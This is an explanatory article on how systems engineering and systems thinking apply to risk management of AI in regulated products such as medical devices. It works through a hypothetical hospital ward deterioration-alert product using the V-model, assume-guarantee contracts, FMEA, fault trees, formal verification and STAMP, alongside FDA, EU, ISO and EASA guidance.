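# Systems engineering and systems thinking in the risk management of AI in regulated products

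## Components, systems and risk in a regulated product

A regulated product is one that a manufacturer may sell, or an operator may use, only under rules that require its risks to be acceptable. Examples include medical devices, cars and aircraft systems. Many of these products now contain a trained model, which is software whose behaviour comes from fitting it to data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Risk management means finding out how a product could hurt people or damage property or the environment, judging how likely and how serious the harm would be, and reducing the risk.

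Systems engineering is a managed process for building products with many interacting parts, and systems thinking is a way of explaining how such products behave. Specialists disagree about how to apply them when a product includes AI. Some would put most of the effort into testing the model, and others into analysing the people, procedures and equipment around it.

### What makes a product regulated

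Regulation starts from a product's intended use, meaning the purpose, users and conditions for which it is authorised. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2017), which governs medical devices, the manufacturer's statements in the label, instructions, clinical evaluation and sales material determine that purpose, so an advertisement can widen what the manufacturer has to prove. Software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it to monitor or predict disease.

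American law sets a different boundary. Congress has excluded some decision-support software from the definition of a device, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration, the US device regulator, applies the exclusion. As the National Law Review reported, the new guidance dropped most of the language under which software for time-critical decisions automatically counted as a device. But a review by the consultancy Hardian Health, *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*, points to a remaining example in which software that predicts a cardiovascular event within 24 hours is still a device. Software that warns of a patient's collapse some hours ahead looks very similar to that example.

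How much a manufacturer must prove before selling a device depends on the device's risk. FDA's *How to Study and Market Your Device* describes three risk classes. For the highest class, which includes devices that sustain life, the manufacturer must submit scientific evidence that the device is safe and effective for its intended use. Most devices in the middle class need only a 510(k) notification, in which the manufacturer shows that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. Some low-risk devices need no submission, though rules on manufacturing and labelling still apply.

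An April letter from the FDA (2026) to the company Etiometry illustrates what clearance involves. It covers software that calculates risk indices for intensive-care patients, which Etiometry compared to an earlier version of the same platform. The permitted uses are narrow. One index, for inadequate oxygen delivery, is for children up to age 12 after surgery and for adults who are not on mechanical circulatory support. Staff must not use the software as an active monitor or base a decision on an index alone. After sale, the manufacturer must also report adverse events, run a quality management system, and review, approve and document design changes, including those that need no new submission.

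### The ward-alert product

A hypothetical product of the same general kind is software that predicts deterioration in adult patients on general hospital wards and alerts a nurse. Its intended use is to help trained nurses decide which patient to see first, and it does not replace routine observation. It depends on seven parts when in use.

| Part | What it does | Who supplies or runs it |
|---|---|---|
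| Model | Turns a patient's recent measurements into a deterioration score | Manufacturer |
| Data feeds | Carry vital signs, laboratory results and bed location out of the hospital's record system | Hospital and its record-system vendor |
| Display | Shows scores on a ward screen and sends an alert to a nurse's phone when a score crosses a threshold | Manufacturer, with settings that the hospital chooses |
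| Staff | Take and enter measurements, read alerts, go to the patient | Hospital |
| Escalation procedure | Sets out when to call a doctor and what happens if nobody responds | Hospital |
| Network | Links the record system, the software and the phones | Hospital's IT department |
| Supplier | Updates the model and repairs faults | Manufacturer or its contractor |

AgileMD's eCART software estimates the risk that an adult ward patient will die or move to intensive care. According to the regulatory summary that Innolitics reproduces, it calculates a score only when someone documents a vital sign. Nurses' charting is therefore part of the system that produces the score.

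The model, the display and a data feed are components, meaning parts with their own specifications that engineers can test separately. The system is the product in use, together with the people, procedures, organisations and infrastructure that affect its safety. European Union law defines "system" more narrowly, as a combination of products that work together for a medical purpose, which leaves out the nurse and the escalation procedure. People who agree that "the system" needs assessment may therefore mean different things.

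In *Emergence*, Adcock, Jackson and colleagues quote the systems theorist Peter Checkland, who describes emergent properties as "meaningful only when attributed to the whole, not to its parts". Their example is controlled flight. The wings, engines and control system cannot fly separately, so an engineer who wants to predict flight has to consider all of them and how they connect. They also distinguish emergence that designers can predict from emergence that nobody notices until a test, or until the system meets an unanticipated situation in operation.

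Safety is an emergent property in this sense. The textbook chapter *Safety* argues that a machine learning model cannot injure anyone by itself, and that danger arises only when software moves something in the world or a person acts on its output. A deterioration score that stays in a database neither harms nor helps a patient. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* reports on a tool that researchers tested across more than 764,000 patient encounters at five US hospitals. Sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die in hospital when clinicians acted on its alerts. Any benefit from the alerts came through the staff's response, but the 18% figure does not isolate that benefit, because patients whose clinicians responded may have differed from the others in ways that also affect survival.

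### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm means injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards in the control and feedback between parts, people and organisations. In STPA, a hazard is more specifically a system state that leads to a loss under worst-case conditions. For the ward-alert product, one such state is "a patient is deteriorating and no clinician who could act knows it". This state may not lead to harm, because the patient may still recover or a visitor may raise the alarm.

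Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a committee of US experts, applies this idea both to rare catastrophes, such as a reactor meltdown, and to frequent, less severe events, such as car crashes. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the manufacturer has added risk controls. The committee considers a system safe when its risk is below the level society tolerates, which varies with the setting. For example, people accept more risk from a military aircraft than from an airliner.

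Reliability differs from safety, although the two are easy to confuse. A reliable component does what its specification requires nearly every time. *Safety* uses an illustration from the engineer Nancy Leveson. Thicker walls make a tank of flammable gas less likely to burst, but if it does burst, it may do so at a higher pressure and cause a worse explosion. A tank with thinner, less reliable walls can be safer if it has a relief valve. On the ward, a more accurate model makes fewer mistakes, but each remaining mistake can be as dangerous as before. A mediocre model may do little harm if nurses also measure every patient at regular intervals and act on what they find.

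### The V-model

Systems engineers commonly organise a project as a V. *Vee (V) Model (glossary)*, an entry in the online systems engineering reference SEBoK, gives Kevin Forsberg and Harold Mooz's 1991 definition, in which the project starts with users' needs at the upper left and ends with a user-validated system at the upper right. Engineers work down the left leg, breaking the needs into requirements for smaller and smaller parts. They build the parts at the bottom, then work up the right leg, putting the parts together and testing each larger assembly.

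*Systems Engineering and ITS Project Development*, a US guide to traffic-management technology, names the levels, and they apply easily to a hospital. The top level is the concept of operations, which records who will use the system, where and for what. For the ward alert, the entry might be that nurses on a general ward will use the system to reach deteriorating patients sooner. The system requirements come next, for example that an alert must reach the nurse named on the ward's assignment list within a stated time after someone enters a measurement. High-level design divides the product into subsystems and defines the interfaces between them, such as the units used for results in the laboratory feed. Detailed design specifies how each part works, including the rule the display uses to compare a score with the threshold.

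A written plan links each of these levels to its counterpart on the opposite leg. Detailed design pairs with unit testing, high-level design with subsystem verification, system requirements with system verification, and the concept of operations with system validation. Engineers write the plans on the way down so that they must decide how to test a requirement while they can still change it cheaply. The National Academies note that errors found late cost far more to repair.

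*Systems Engineering for ITS*, from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), distinguishes verification, which answers "Did we build the system correctly?", from validation, which answers "Did we build the right system?" An alert that reaches the listed nurse on time passes verification, but the product may still fail validation if nurses silence their phones because most alerts are false.

Traceability connects the stages of the V. Engineers link every user need to a requirement, every requirement to a part of the design, and so on to a test, and they can follow these links in both directions. FHWA expects them to maintain the links after delivery so that they can see what a later change affects. *Vee Life Cycle Model*, by Fairley, Forsberg and colleagues, calls for validation throughout development, with users checking the design as it takes shape.

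The V-model allows for interactions between parts. According to the National Academies, a major aspect of verification and validation is working out whether a combination of unlike components will be safe. They also point to the role people play in causing and preventing harm, which the V-model captures poorly. An engineer can write a requirement for a display, but it is harder to write one that ensures a tired nurse will notice it.

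### Systems engineering and systems thinking

In *What is Systems Engineering?*, the International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE), the field's professional body, describes systems engineering as an approach to the successful realisation, use and retirement of engineered systems, and systems thinking as the perspective behind it. A systems thinker looks first at the whole, and at the relationships between parts, which often matter more than the parts themselves.

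In practice, systems engineering and systems thinking lead to different work. A systems engineer on the ward-alert project manages requirements, interfaces and integration. If the laboratory changes the units of a test result, the engineer knows which document describes that interface, who must approve the change and which tests to repeat. Systems thinking produces explanations, usually in terms of interaction and feedback. Suppose that nurses come to trust the alerts and, on a busy shift, measure patients with low scores less often. Like eCART, the software calculates a new score only when it receives a new measurement, so the low scores stay on the screen for longer and seem to justify measuring those patients even less often. This can happen without any part failing. The feedback loop runs through the model, the screen and the nurses' judgement, so inspecting any one of them would not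 reveal it.

A team can do systems engineering without systems thinking, or the reverse. It can complete every document in the V-model without asking how nurses will change their habits once the alerts arrive. It can also draw the feedback loop on a whiteboard without turning it into a requirement that somebody has to meet, such as an on-screen warning when a score is old.

### Why a trained model strains the V-model

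Engineers cannot fully specify what the deterioration model should do, although the left leg of the V assumes they can do this for every component. If doctors could state exactly which combinations of pulse, blood pressure, age and laboratory results come before a collapse, a programmer could write the rule and nobody would need to train a model. According to the National Academies, a learned component has a set of training examples instead of a written functional specification. The examples cannot cover every possible combination of inputs, so the specification is always incomplete. Between the examples, safety depends on the assumption that the model's scores vary smoothly. A patient whose measurements fall between those of two recorded patients should get a score between theirs, but some learning algorithms do not reliably produce such scores.

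The manufacturer can still set written targets. One might be that the model flags at least a certain share of the patients who later deteriorate. Another is calibration, which means that among patients given a probability *p* of deterioration, a share *p* should deteriorate. Engineers can verify both on test data. But these targets apply to groups of patients, so they do not determine the right score for an individual patient, and a model can meet them while failing badly on some small group.

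The National Academies would keep the V-model but change the work on each leg. On the way down, designers would specify how much data is needed and which kinds of variation it must contain. To estimate how much data a given accuracy target needs, they would plot a learning curve, which shows how accuracy rises with the amount of training data. The target is a compromise between the cost of data, the error rate and the cost of catching errors elsewhere in the design, so it depends on the system around the model. On the way up, a separate team would collect its own test data and measure errors within each scenario, because training tends to improve accuracy on common cases while reducing it on rare ones.

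Even with these changes, models often do worse when patients differ from those in the training data, as when a veterans' hospital installs an imaging model trained at a university hospital. Developers can test for this in advance. The eCART model was trained on nearly a million patient encounters at seven hospitals, then tested on almost two million from 21 others (Polsky Center, 2024). That is strong evidence about the model's scores, but much weaker evidence about how nurses at the next hospital will use them. The right leg of the V is supposed to answer such questions before release, but the National Academies conclude that some assumptions behind a learned component cannot be checked before deployment, in particular the assumption that the data covered every important way future cases might vary.

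### How a patient can come to harm when the model meets its specification

Late one evening a patient moves from a surgical ward to a medical ward. The hospital's record system shows the new bed at once, but the list that assigns nurses to patients changes only at the end of the shift. A nurse on the medical ward records the patient's vital signs, and the model correctly calculates a high score. The software sends an alert within the required time, but it goes to the surgical nurse still on the assignment list. That nurse knows that the patient has left, assumes that the medical ward has received the same alert, and taps "acknowledge" to clear the phone. Under the escalation procedure, a doctor gets a call only when an alert goes unacknowledged, so nobody calls one. The patient gets worse until the next round of observations, and treatment comes too late to prevent lasting injury.

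Every component did what its specification required. Retraining the model would not have helped, since the score was correct. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which lists the ways each part can fail and traces the effects on the whole system, would have caught the problem only if someone had thought to include an out-of-date assignment list as a failure. The system would also have passed verification, because the requirement was for the alert to reach the nurse on the list, and it did. Validation on a working ward might have exposed the problem if the trial had included an evening transfer.

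Some fixes are easy to imagine, such as routing alerts by bed instead of by the assignment list, or requiring the nurse who acknowledges an alert to name the person going to the patient. It is less obvious who should have thought of them, because the manufacturer does not keep the assignment list, and the hospital did not design the button that clears an alert without anyone going to the bedside.

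## The view that each component should be verified against its specification

In the evening transfer, nobody had specified how soon the assignment list must change after a patient moves. Engineers who favour component verification would treat this as a missing specification. They would write one, name the department that must meet it, and test it. They would spend most of the risk-management effort stating what each part must do and what it needs from the parts it connects to, then checking both.

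### Why engineers test parts separately

A component test is repeatable. An engineer can run the same 10,000 patient records through two versions of the deterioration model, and any difference in the scores comes from the model. A trial on a working ward lacks this control because staffing and the mix of patients change from month to month. The engineer can also rerun the component test overnight after every change, but a hospital could not repeat a trial that often.

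Separate specifications also make it clear who has to fix a fault. If potassium results arrive in the wrong units, the engineer can check the interface document for the laboratory feed to see whether the laboratory or the manufacturer departed from it. The standards that device makers follow in Europe already assume this kind of division. *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU* (Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen, 2024) explains that a manufacturer splits medical software into items and then into units, the smallest parts, and verifies the result at unit, integration and system level. The manufacturer decides how finely to divide the software. AI components come under the same design controls, but the paper adds that clinical software's reliance on data calls for some controls that cover the entire system.

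Engineers use assume-guarantee reasoning to combine the results of separate component tests into a conclusion about the whole product. Without a way to combine them, these tests would be of little use.

### Assume-guarantee reasoning

Each component gets a contract that states what it needs from its surroundings (the assumption, *A*) and what it delivers whenever *A* holds (the guarantee, *G*). If engineers have verified one component against the contract (*A*₁, *G*₁) and another against (*A*₂, *G*₂), and *G*₁ implies *A*₂, then *G*₂ holds whenever *A*₁ does, and engineers don't have to test the two components in every combination. In *The Future of Safety for SaMD* (software as a medical device), Malhotra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) recommend such contracts for individual units of code.

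Contracts for three parts of the ward-alert product might look like this, with invented numbers.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Vital-signs feed | Nurses enter each measurement within 10 minutes of taking it | The measurement reaches the model within 1 minute, in the agreed units |
| Model | Measurements are in the agreed units and at most 15 minutes old, and the patients resemble those in the test data | The model flags at least 85% of patients who go on to deteriorate |
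| Display | The assignment list names the nurse now caring for the patient | An alert reaches that nurse's phone within 1 minute |

The feed's contract meets the model's need for recent data, since 10 minutes plus 1 minute is less than 15. Three assumptions have no guarantee: that nurses enter measurements promptly, that the patients resemble those in the test data, and that the assignment list is current. An engineer who had drawn up this table before release would have had to ask the hospital about the list, which might have prevented the injury in the evening transfer.

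The reasoning also works when guarantees are only probabilistic. If the contracts fail with probabilities *ε*₁, *ε*₂ and so on, the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of these probabilities, whether or not the failures are independent.

Contracts are harder to verify when they depend on each other. If nurses measure low-scoring patients less often, the scores affect the measurements as well as depending on them, so engineers cannot verify one contract first and then use it to verify the other. They need to break the circle, for example with a fixed measurement schedule that applies whatever the score.

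### FMEA and one row of it

Failure mode and effects analysis works upwards from each component in turn. Many teams score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection. A higher detection score means that people are less likely to notice the failure before it does harm. Teams then multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number. Here is one row for the ward alert, set out vertically.

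| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Component | Vital-signs feed |
| Function | Send each new measurement to the model within 1 minute |
| Failure mode | The feed stops |
| Cause | An update to the record system changes the message format |
| Effect on other parts | The model calculates no new scores and the display keeps showing the old ones |
| Effect on the patient | Staff miss the deterioration until the next round, and treatment comes late |
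| Existing control | The IT department gets a message after 60 minutes without data |
| Severity | 9 |
| Occurrence | 3 |
| Detection | 4 |
| Priority number | 9 × 3 × 4 = 108 |
| Action and owner | The manufacturer adds the age of each score to the display, with a warning to nurses after 15 minutes without data |
| Number after the action | 9 × 3 × 2 = 54 |

The warning makes it more likely that somebody notices the patient, but the severity stays at 9 because a patient whom nobody notices is in as much danger as before.

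A priority number is a rank, not a probability. A frequent nuisance with severity 3, occurrence 9 and detection 4 would also score 108, so a sensible team looks at every row with a high severity, whatever its priority number.

FMEA suits a data feed better than a trained model, because a feed either delivers a measurement or does not, while a model can fail without anything breaking. Beta-blockers, for example, slow the pulse, so a model that relies heavily on pulse may give falsely low scores to patients who take them. The team can enter "score too low for patients on beta-blockers" as a failure mode, but it must first think of that group, and then test the model on it to fill in the occurrence column. Researchers have tested experimentally whether STPA finds hazards that FMEA overlooks.

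### A small fault tree

Fault tree analysis runs in the opposite direction. Engineers start from an unwanted event and work down to the failures that could produce it, joining them with gates. The event above an AND gate happens only if all the events below it happen, while an OR gate requires only one. The probabilities in this sketch are again invented and apply to each patient who deteriorates.

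- **Nobody responds in time (AND)**
  - Routine observation misses the deterioration: 0.10
  - **No alert reaches the right nurse (OR)**
    - The feed has stopped: 0.002
    - The model scores the patient below the threshold: 0.15
    - The alert goes astray: 0.01

If the failures are independent, the OR gate gives 1 − (0.998 × 0.85 × 0.99), or about 0.16. The AND gate multiplies this by 0.10, so about 16 in every 1,000 deteriorating patients get no response in time. Engineers can use the tree to decide which specification to tighten. Halving the model's misses would reduce the figure to about 9 in 1,000, while a perfect feed would barely change it.

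This calculation is weakest in assuming that the failures are independent. A nurse who is too busy to measure a patient misses the deterioration, and the model then has nothing to score. If half of the missed observations happen this way, at least 50 in 1,000 patients get no response, about three times the first estimate. Fault tree analysts call this a common-cause failure and can add it to the tree once they know about it, but they would not find it by testing the feed, the model or the display.

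### Specifying and testing a trained model

The National Academies committee focused on physical systems such as automated vehicles and health-care robots, but its eight findings on engineering with learned components mostly apply to a ward alert too. The committee starts from the premise that these components make significant numbers of errors, partly because sensors capture incomplete information and partly because the components are statistical. Its remedies still use component specifications but change what they contain.

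Developers can begin deciding how much data a component needs, and how varied it must be, by listing scenarios that together cover the intended conditions of use. For the ward alert, these might include the first night after surgery, patients who take drugs that slow the pulse, and patients with no recent laboratory results. Several teams can write the data requirements independently, and close agreement between the teams is a sign that the requirements are sound.

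Engineers set an error limit for each scenario and make it stricter where an error would do more harm. They can train the model accordingly by giving more harmful errors more weight. Verifying performance for a small group is hard because it takes many test cases from that group. If a model makes no errors on *n* independent test cases, engineers can be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 3/*n*. To support a limit of 1% for patients on beta-blockers, they would need to test the model on about 300 such patients with no errors.

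A model can also get good results by using a shortcut. The committee mentions a system for telling bears from dogs that relied on the snow in the background. A deterioration model might use the time a blood test was ordered, because a test ordered at three in the morning suggests that a doctor is already worried. It would then score well on past records but give little help with patients nobody is worried about yet. Engineers can look for shortcuts by changing inputs that should not matter, such as the time of the order, and checking whether the model's output changes.

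The committee also asks that components report calibrated estimates of their uncertainty, so that the rest of the system can act cautiously. A car that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and scan it again, and the ward software could request a repeat measurement. The committee distinguishes uncertainty caused by too little data, which more data will reduce, from uncertainty caused by noisy measurements or unrecorded facts. Calibration needs relatively few examples, but they must resemble the cases the component will meet in use.

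Each learned component should have a detector that raises an alarm when an input is too unlike the training data to handle reliably. Another detector should check whether the whole system is still operating in the conditions its designers intended. Developers then collect the unfamiliar cases, retrain the model and verify it again. Such detectors are hard to specify, because once developers have examples of an unfamiliar case, they will usually want to train on them, and the case stops being unfamiliar. They are also hard to trust, because a deep network tends to represent only the features its training task required. If a new kind of patient differs in some other respect, the network can represent them much like the patients in its training data.

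The committee concludes that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because their statistical assumptions discount rare events and they cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. It wants researchers to redesign these components to maintain a verified level of accuracy across their intended conditions.

### The distance between 97% and one error in a billion

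George Pappas, who chaired the committee, said that people in machine learning may be happy with 95 or 97% performance, while engineers of safety-critical systems want error rates of 10⁻⁹ (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*). The National Academies give a similar comparison, using an accuracy of 97.0% on the image-recognition benchmark ImageNet. An error rate of 3% is thirty million times the 10⁻⁹ target. The ImageNet figure comes from a 2019 paper, and newer models do better, but even a model with 99.9% accuracy would have an error rate a million times the target.

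The comparison is loose, because an image benchmark counts errors per picture, most of which would harm nobody, while aviation engineers usually apply 10⁻⁹ to catastrophic failures per hour of flight. Even so, testing alone cannot establish a rate that low. By the 3/*n* rule, a manufacturer would need about three billion test cases without an error to support it. A hospital that produced 5,000 scores a day would take more than 1,600 years to generate that many cases.

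The committee therefore looks to the design of the system around the model. Engineers can add radar and laser sensors that work when a camera fails, or let the system rely on the model only when its reported uncertainty is low. Six detectors that are each wrong 3% of the time would all be wrong together in fewer than one case in a billion if their errors were independent, but fog can affect several sensors at once. Thomas Dietterich, another committee member, said in the same webinar that designs need guardrails that detect a likely mistake and switch to a more reliable backup. These measures still depend on component tests, because engineers must know how often and when each component fails. Because of these measures, a model's accuracy alone is not enough to determine whether the product is safe.

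A ward alert does not need an error rate of 10⁻⁹, because nurses observe patients whether or not it works. The gap matters most where a model's output leads to action without a person checking it first.

### Guidance for medical devices

ISO 14971, the main international standard for managing medical device risks, applies to all devices and has no separate process for machine learning. In 2023 the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a US standards body, published TIR34971, guidance on applying the standard to machine learning, which is known in Britain as BS/AAMI 34971. *Data Bias in AI/ML-Enabled MedTech Takes Center Stage* (Schmitt, 2024) reports, based on accounts from people who worked on both documents, that TIR34971 became the source for an international one. ISO published that document, ISO/TS 24971-2, in June 2026 (ISO, 2026).

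The successor adds no requirements to ISO 14971, according to the final draft that ISO (2026) put to a vote in February. Some of its advice on components is strict. Manufacturers should decide what performance they will accept before they develop the model, so that they don't adjust the target to fit the test results. They should also keep test data separate from training data. The draft distinguishes these performance criteria from the criteria for acceptable risk, so a model can reach its accuracy target and still leave a risk that the manufacturer must reduce. It also recommends a risk team that looks beyond the model, with members who know the computing platform, how people use the device and the clinical workflow. A member who knew the clinical workflow might well have asked what happens to an alert when a patient changes wards.

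The published specification does not cover devices that use large language models or other generative AI. Pat Baird, who worked on both documents, told Schmitt the AAMI report was "a snapshot in time", written when generative AI was much less common. ISO 14971 is voluntary, but regulators generally expect manufacturers to follow it, and makers of products with a language model would have to do so without this guidance.

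### Learning assurance in aviation

The second issue of the AI concept paper from EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, published in March 2024, describes the engineering in more detail. Under what EASA calls learning assurance, developers must show with adequate confidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements and cope with new data and disturbances. EASA draws a boundary around an "AI/ML constituent", which contains at least one trained model and the conventional software that prepares its inputs and processes its outputs. Each constituent has an operational design domain, a detailed description of the conditions in which it must work. Engineers use this description to choose training data and later to monitor incoming data in service. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a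 Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, also treat this domain as central to learning assurance.

EASA initially limited its reliance on the method. It said it would not at first accept applications in which parts trained on labelled examples were assigned either of the two highest assurance levels, which aircraft makers use for the functions whose failure would be most dangerous. It cited limited experience in service and a lack of agreed ways to meet some of the hardest objectives.

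Much of the aviation material is still in draft. In June 2026 EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of the concept paper, which adds advanced automation and further AI techniques, and took comments until 12 August. EASA separately proposed detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. Bailey (2025) wrote in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that a second proposal, due in 2026, would extend the framework to individual areas of aviation, but a paper EASA (2026) presented in September listed only the first.

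SAE International and EUROCAE are writing a joint industry standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for learned components in aircraft and ground equipment. In August 2025 they aimed to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). EUROCAE's working group page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026, and some of the supporting reports are due in mid-2027. A US research report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

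### Formal verification

Tests sample a component's behaviour, whereas formal verification uses mathematical proof to cover every execution that the specification allows. Malhotra and colleagues argue that the makers of artificial organs and insulin pumps should adopt formal verification. The group has a commercial interest in this conclusion because it includes co-founders of Assurea, and the chief executive and chief technology officer of Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification.

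The methods they recommend suit different stages of development. Static analysis can prove that code never divides by zero or reads outside an array. A theorem prover can show that a unit satisfies its contract for every permitted input. A model checker explores every path through a simplified model of the design and, when a property fails, produces the sequence of steps that breaks it. On the ward, engineers might want to prove that every alert left unacknowledged for five minutes reaches a doctor. A model checker could find a failure that a tester would have to think of first, in which a nurse logs off just as the alert goes out, the alert waits for a phone nobody is carrying, and the five-minute timer never starts.

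The record in other industries is good, though much of it is reported by the developers. The software for the driverless trains on line 14 of the Paris Métro was developed with proof in place of unit testing. It went into service in 1998, and its developers report no faults since. Before NASA launched the probe Deep Space 1, analysts used formal methods to find five timing faults in its control software. A fault of the same kind later interrupted the probe's operations in flight.

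Malhotra and colleagues acknowledge the limits of proof, although in places they write as if a proof could ensure that a device never endangers a patient. A proof covers only the properties that somebody wrote down. It rests on assumptions about hardware and surroundings, and a proof about a simplified model also depends on how well that model matches the code. The evening transfer shows the first limit. The surgical nurse acknowledged the alert, so the five-minute property could hold in every possible execution and the patient would still come to harm. Nobody had written down that an acknowledgement must mean that someone is going to the bedside.

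Formal verification is also still of little use for the trained model itself, which Malhotra and colleagues do not discuss. According to the National Academies, existing methods can certify that a model withstands certain narrow classes of deliberate tampering with its inputs, but they do not scale to large networks. It is also unclear how to specify a property such as "there is a car in this image" so that it could be proved. In the ward-alert product, engineers could prove a good deal about the conventional code that routes and escalates alerts, but they would have to test the model.

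### When interface assumptions fail in use

Assume-guarantee reasoning depends on assumptions at the product's boundary with its surroundings, and those are often the ones that fail. The next hospital may have different patients, a record-system vendor may change a message format, or nurses may enter their measurements in a batch at the end of the round. The component contracts still hold in these cases, but they no longer support any conclusion about the patient. Assumptions about people are especially doubtful, because a nurse cannot guarantee a response time as a data feed can. EASA warns that operators may trust an AI system's outputs too much or too little, and that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

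Defenders of component verification answer that engineers can record the assumptions and check them while the product is in use. Malhotra and colleagues propose a register of assumptions, with monitors that run alongside the software and report violations as they happen. In the ward alert case, the software could have compared the patient's bed with the ward of the nurse on the assignment list. It would have found a mismatch as soon as the patient moved, and could have sent the alert to the nurse in charge of the new ward.

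Monitoring works well for assumptions that software can check. It works less well for assumptions about what people do, since a monitor can record that a nurse tapped "acknowledge" but not that the nurse went to the patient. A monitor also covers only the assumptions that somebody thought to put in the register. Detectors for unfamiliar patients do not need such a list, but they can miss a patient who differs in a characteristic that never varied in the training data. When a monitor raises an alarm, somebody needs the time and authority to respond, so the engineer still has to consider the staff and procedures around the product.

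### Products built from AI agents

An AI agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own actions and using other programs as tools. Suppose a manufacturer replaces the ward alert's fixed sequence with an agent that reads the patient's record, decides which results to look up, drafts a message and chooses whom to contact. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) argues that testing the parts is not enough to judge such a product as a whole. It calls for validating the trajectory, meaning the full sequence of states and actions, including what the agent looked up and when it handed over to a person. An agent could make a plausible recommendation from out-of-date laboratory data, and anyone who checked only the final message would miss the fault.

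They trace the difficulty to features that conventional components mostly lack. An agent may act differently each time it starts from the same situation, and nobody can list all the acceptable sequences of actions. Choosing among ten actions at each of twelve steps gives a trillion possible sequences. The agent also uses tools through descriptions in ordinary language. These serve as interface contracts but are imprecise, and a supplier can change them without anyone noticing. An agent with a memory may behave differently next month because of what it stored this month. The boundary that a component test depends on therefore keeps shifting.

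The argument is plausible, but the evidence from practice is thin. Mirto and colleagues classified 262 papers without judging their quality, and one person did the screening. Only 54 of the papers studied agents in real environments, and 190 involved no human participation. Mirto and colleagues acknowledge that there is still little evidence about the trajectories of deployed clinical agents. They also accept that some of the problems are old, since engineers have long had to test programs whose events can occur in different orders.

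They also do not propose giving up component methods. Engineers can still test the stable parts, check the interface to each tool, and control changes to the model. A regulator may approve some of those changes in advance. Engineers can also apply FMEA to a single tool call or handover. For instance, a team might ask what would happen if the agent contacted the doctor named in an old note instead of the one on duty.

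A manufacturer can also restore some of the missing boundary by limiting what the agent controls. Conventional software could check every message against the duty rota and call a doctor after a fixed time, whatever the agent decides. Engineers could then verify the check and the timer in the ordinary way, but they still would not know whether the agent would recognise a patient who needs a doctor before the timer runs out.

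## The view that safety is a matter of controlling the whole system

Once somebody has decided that a product needs a timer that calls a doctor, engineers can verify the timer. Deciding which timers, checks and duties the product needs is harder. Specialists in system safety, a field whose best-known figure is Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, would spend most of the risk-management effort on deciding this. For every dangerous situation, they ask who or what should control it and what could stop that control from working. They look at the nurse, the hospital, the manufacturer and the regulator as well as the software.

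### Accidents as failures of control

FMEA and fault trees treat an accident as the result of parts failing or people making mistakes, while Leveson's accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), treats it as a loss of control. Thomas, Kim and colleagues, including Leveson, write in *System Safety for Health Information Technology Report* (2025) that accidents occur when control over a system's behaviour, including the interactions between its parts, is inadequate in a particular situation. Control can be inadequate because a part has broken, but also when every part works as specified.

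"Control" has a broad meaning here. A relief valve controls the pressure in a tank, an escalation procedure controls what nurses do with an alert, and a regulator controls a manufacturer by granting or refusing authorisation. In each case a controller acts on something below it and receives information back from it. Safety depends on constraints, such as the requirement that a deteriorating patient must not go unseen, and an accident happens when no controller enforces them.

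Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, lists four conditions that a controller, whether a person or a machine, has to meet. It needs a goal, which includes the constraints it must enforce. It must be able to act on the process it controls and to observe the state of that process. It also needs a process model, which is the understanding of the situation on which it bases its actions. A nurse holds this model in memory, while in software it consists of stored data and the assumptions programmers built into the code. Leveson found that accidents often occur when the process model "does not match the process".

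The ward-alert software meets these conditions only in part. Its goal is to bring a clinician to a deteriorating patient, but it can only send messages. It observes the patient when somebody enters a measurement, and it observes the staff through a button on a phone. Its process model assumes that a patient is getting help once an alert has been acknowledged. This assumption was false during the evening transfer, and the software could not detect this.

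Dobbe takes seven lessons from Leveson's 2012 book and applies them to AI. One is the distinction between reliability and safety, which Leveson's gas tank illustrated. Developers train most models by optimising a single measure of success, which makes bad outputs less likely but does not rule them out. Dobbe therefore wants engineers to expect the model to fail and put effective safeguards around it, rather than rely on it to enforce safety constraints. Another lesson is that serious software accidents nearly always come from flawed requirements, not coding errors. Systems also tend to drift towards higher risk as people look for savings. For example, a hospital that has come to trust the alerts might cut one nurse from the night shift, although the manufacturer tested the product with the old staffing.

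### Model metrics as component properties

Developers often report a model's performance as an AUC, or area under the curve. For the deterioration model, this is the probability that a patient who goes on to deteriorate gets a higher score than one who does not. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that such figures are properties of a component, as are benchmark results for fairness, robustness and alignment (how well a model's behaviour fits what people want from it). A higher AUC would not have helped in the evening transfer, where the score was already correct.

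Kroll and colleagues accept that component tests are necessary but object to developers treating the results as evidence of safety. They add that a large general-purpose model may look like a single component with few interactions, but it combines many inputs, parts and human choices, and a filter that screens its outputs is another component. Better performance can also add risk, because people may behave less carefully when they feel protected, as when nurses measure low-scoring patients less often.

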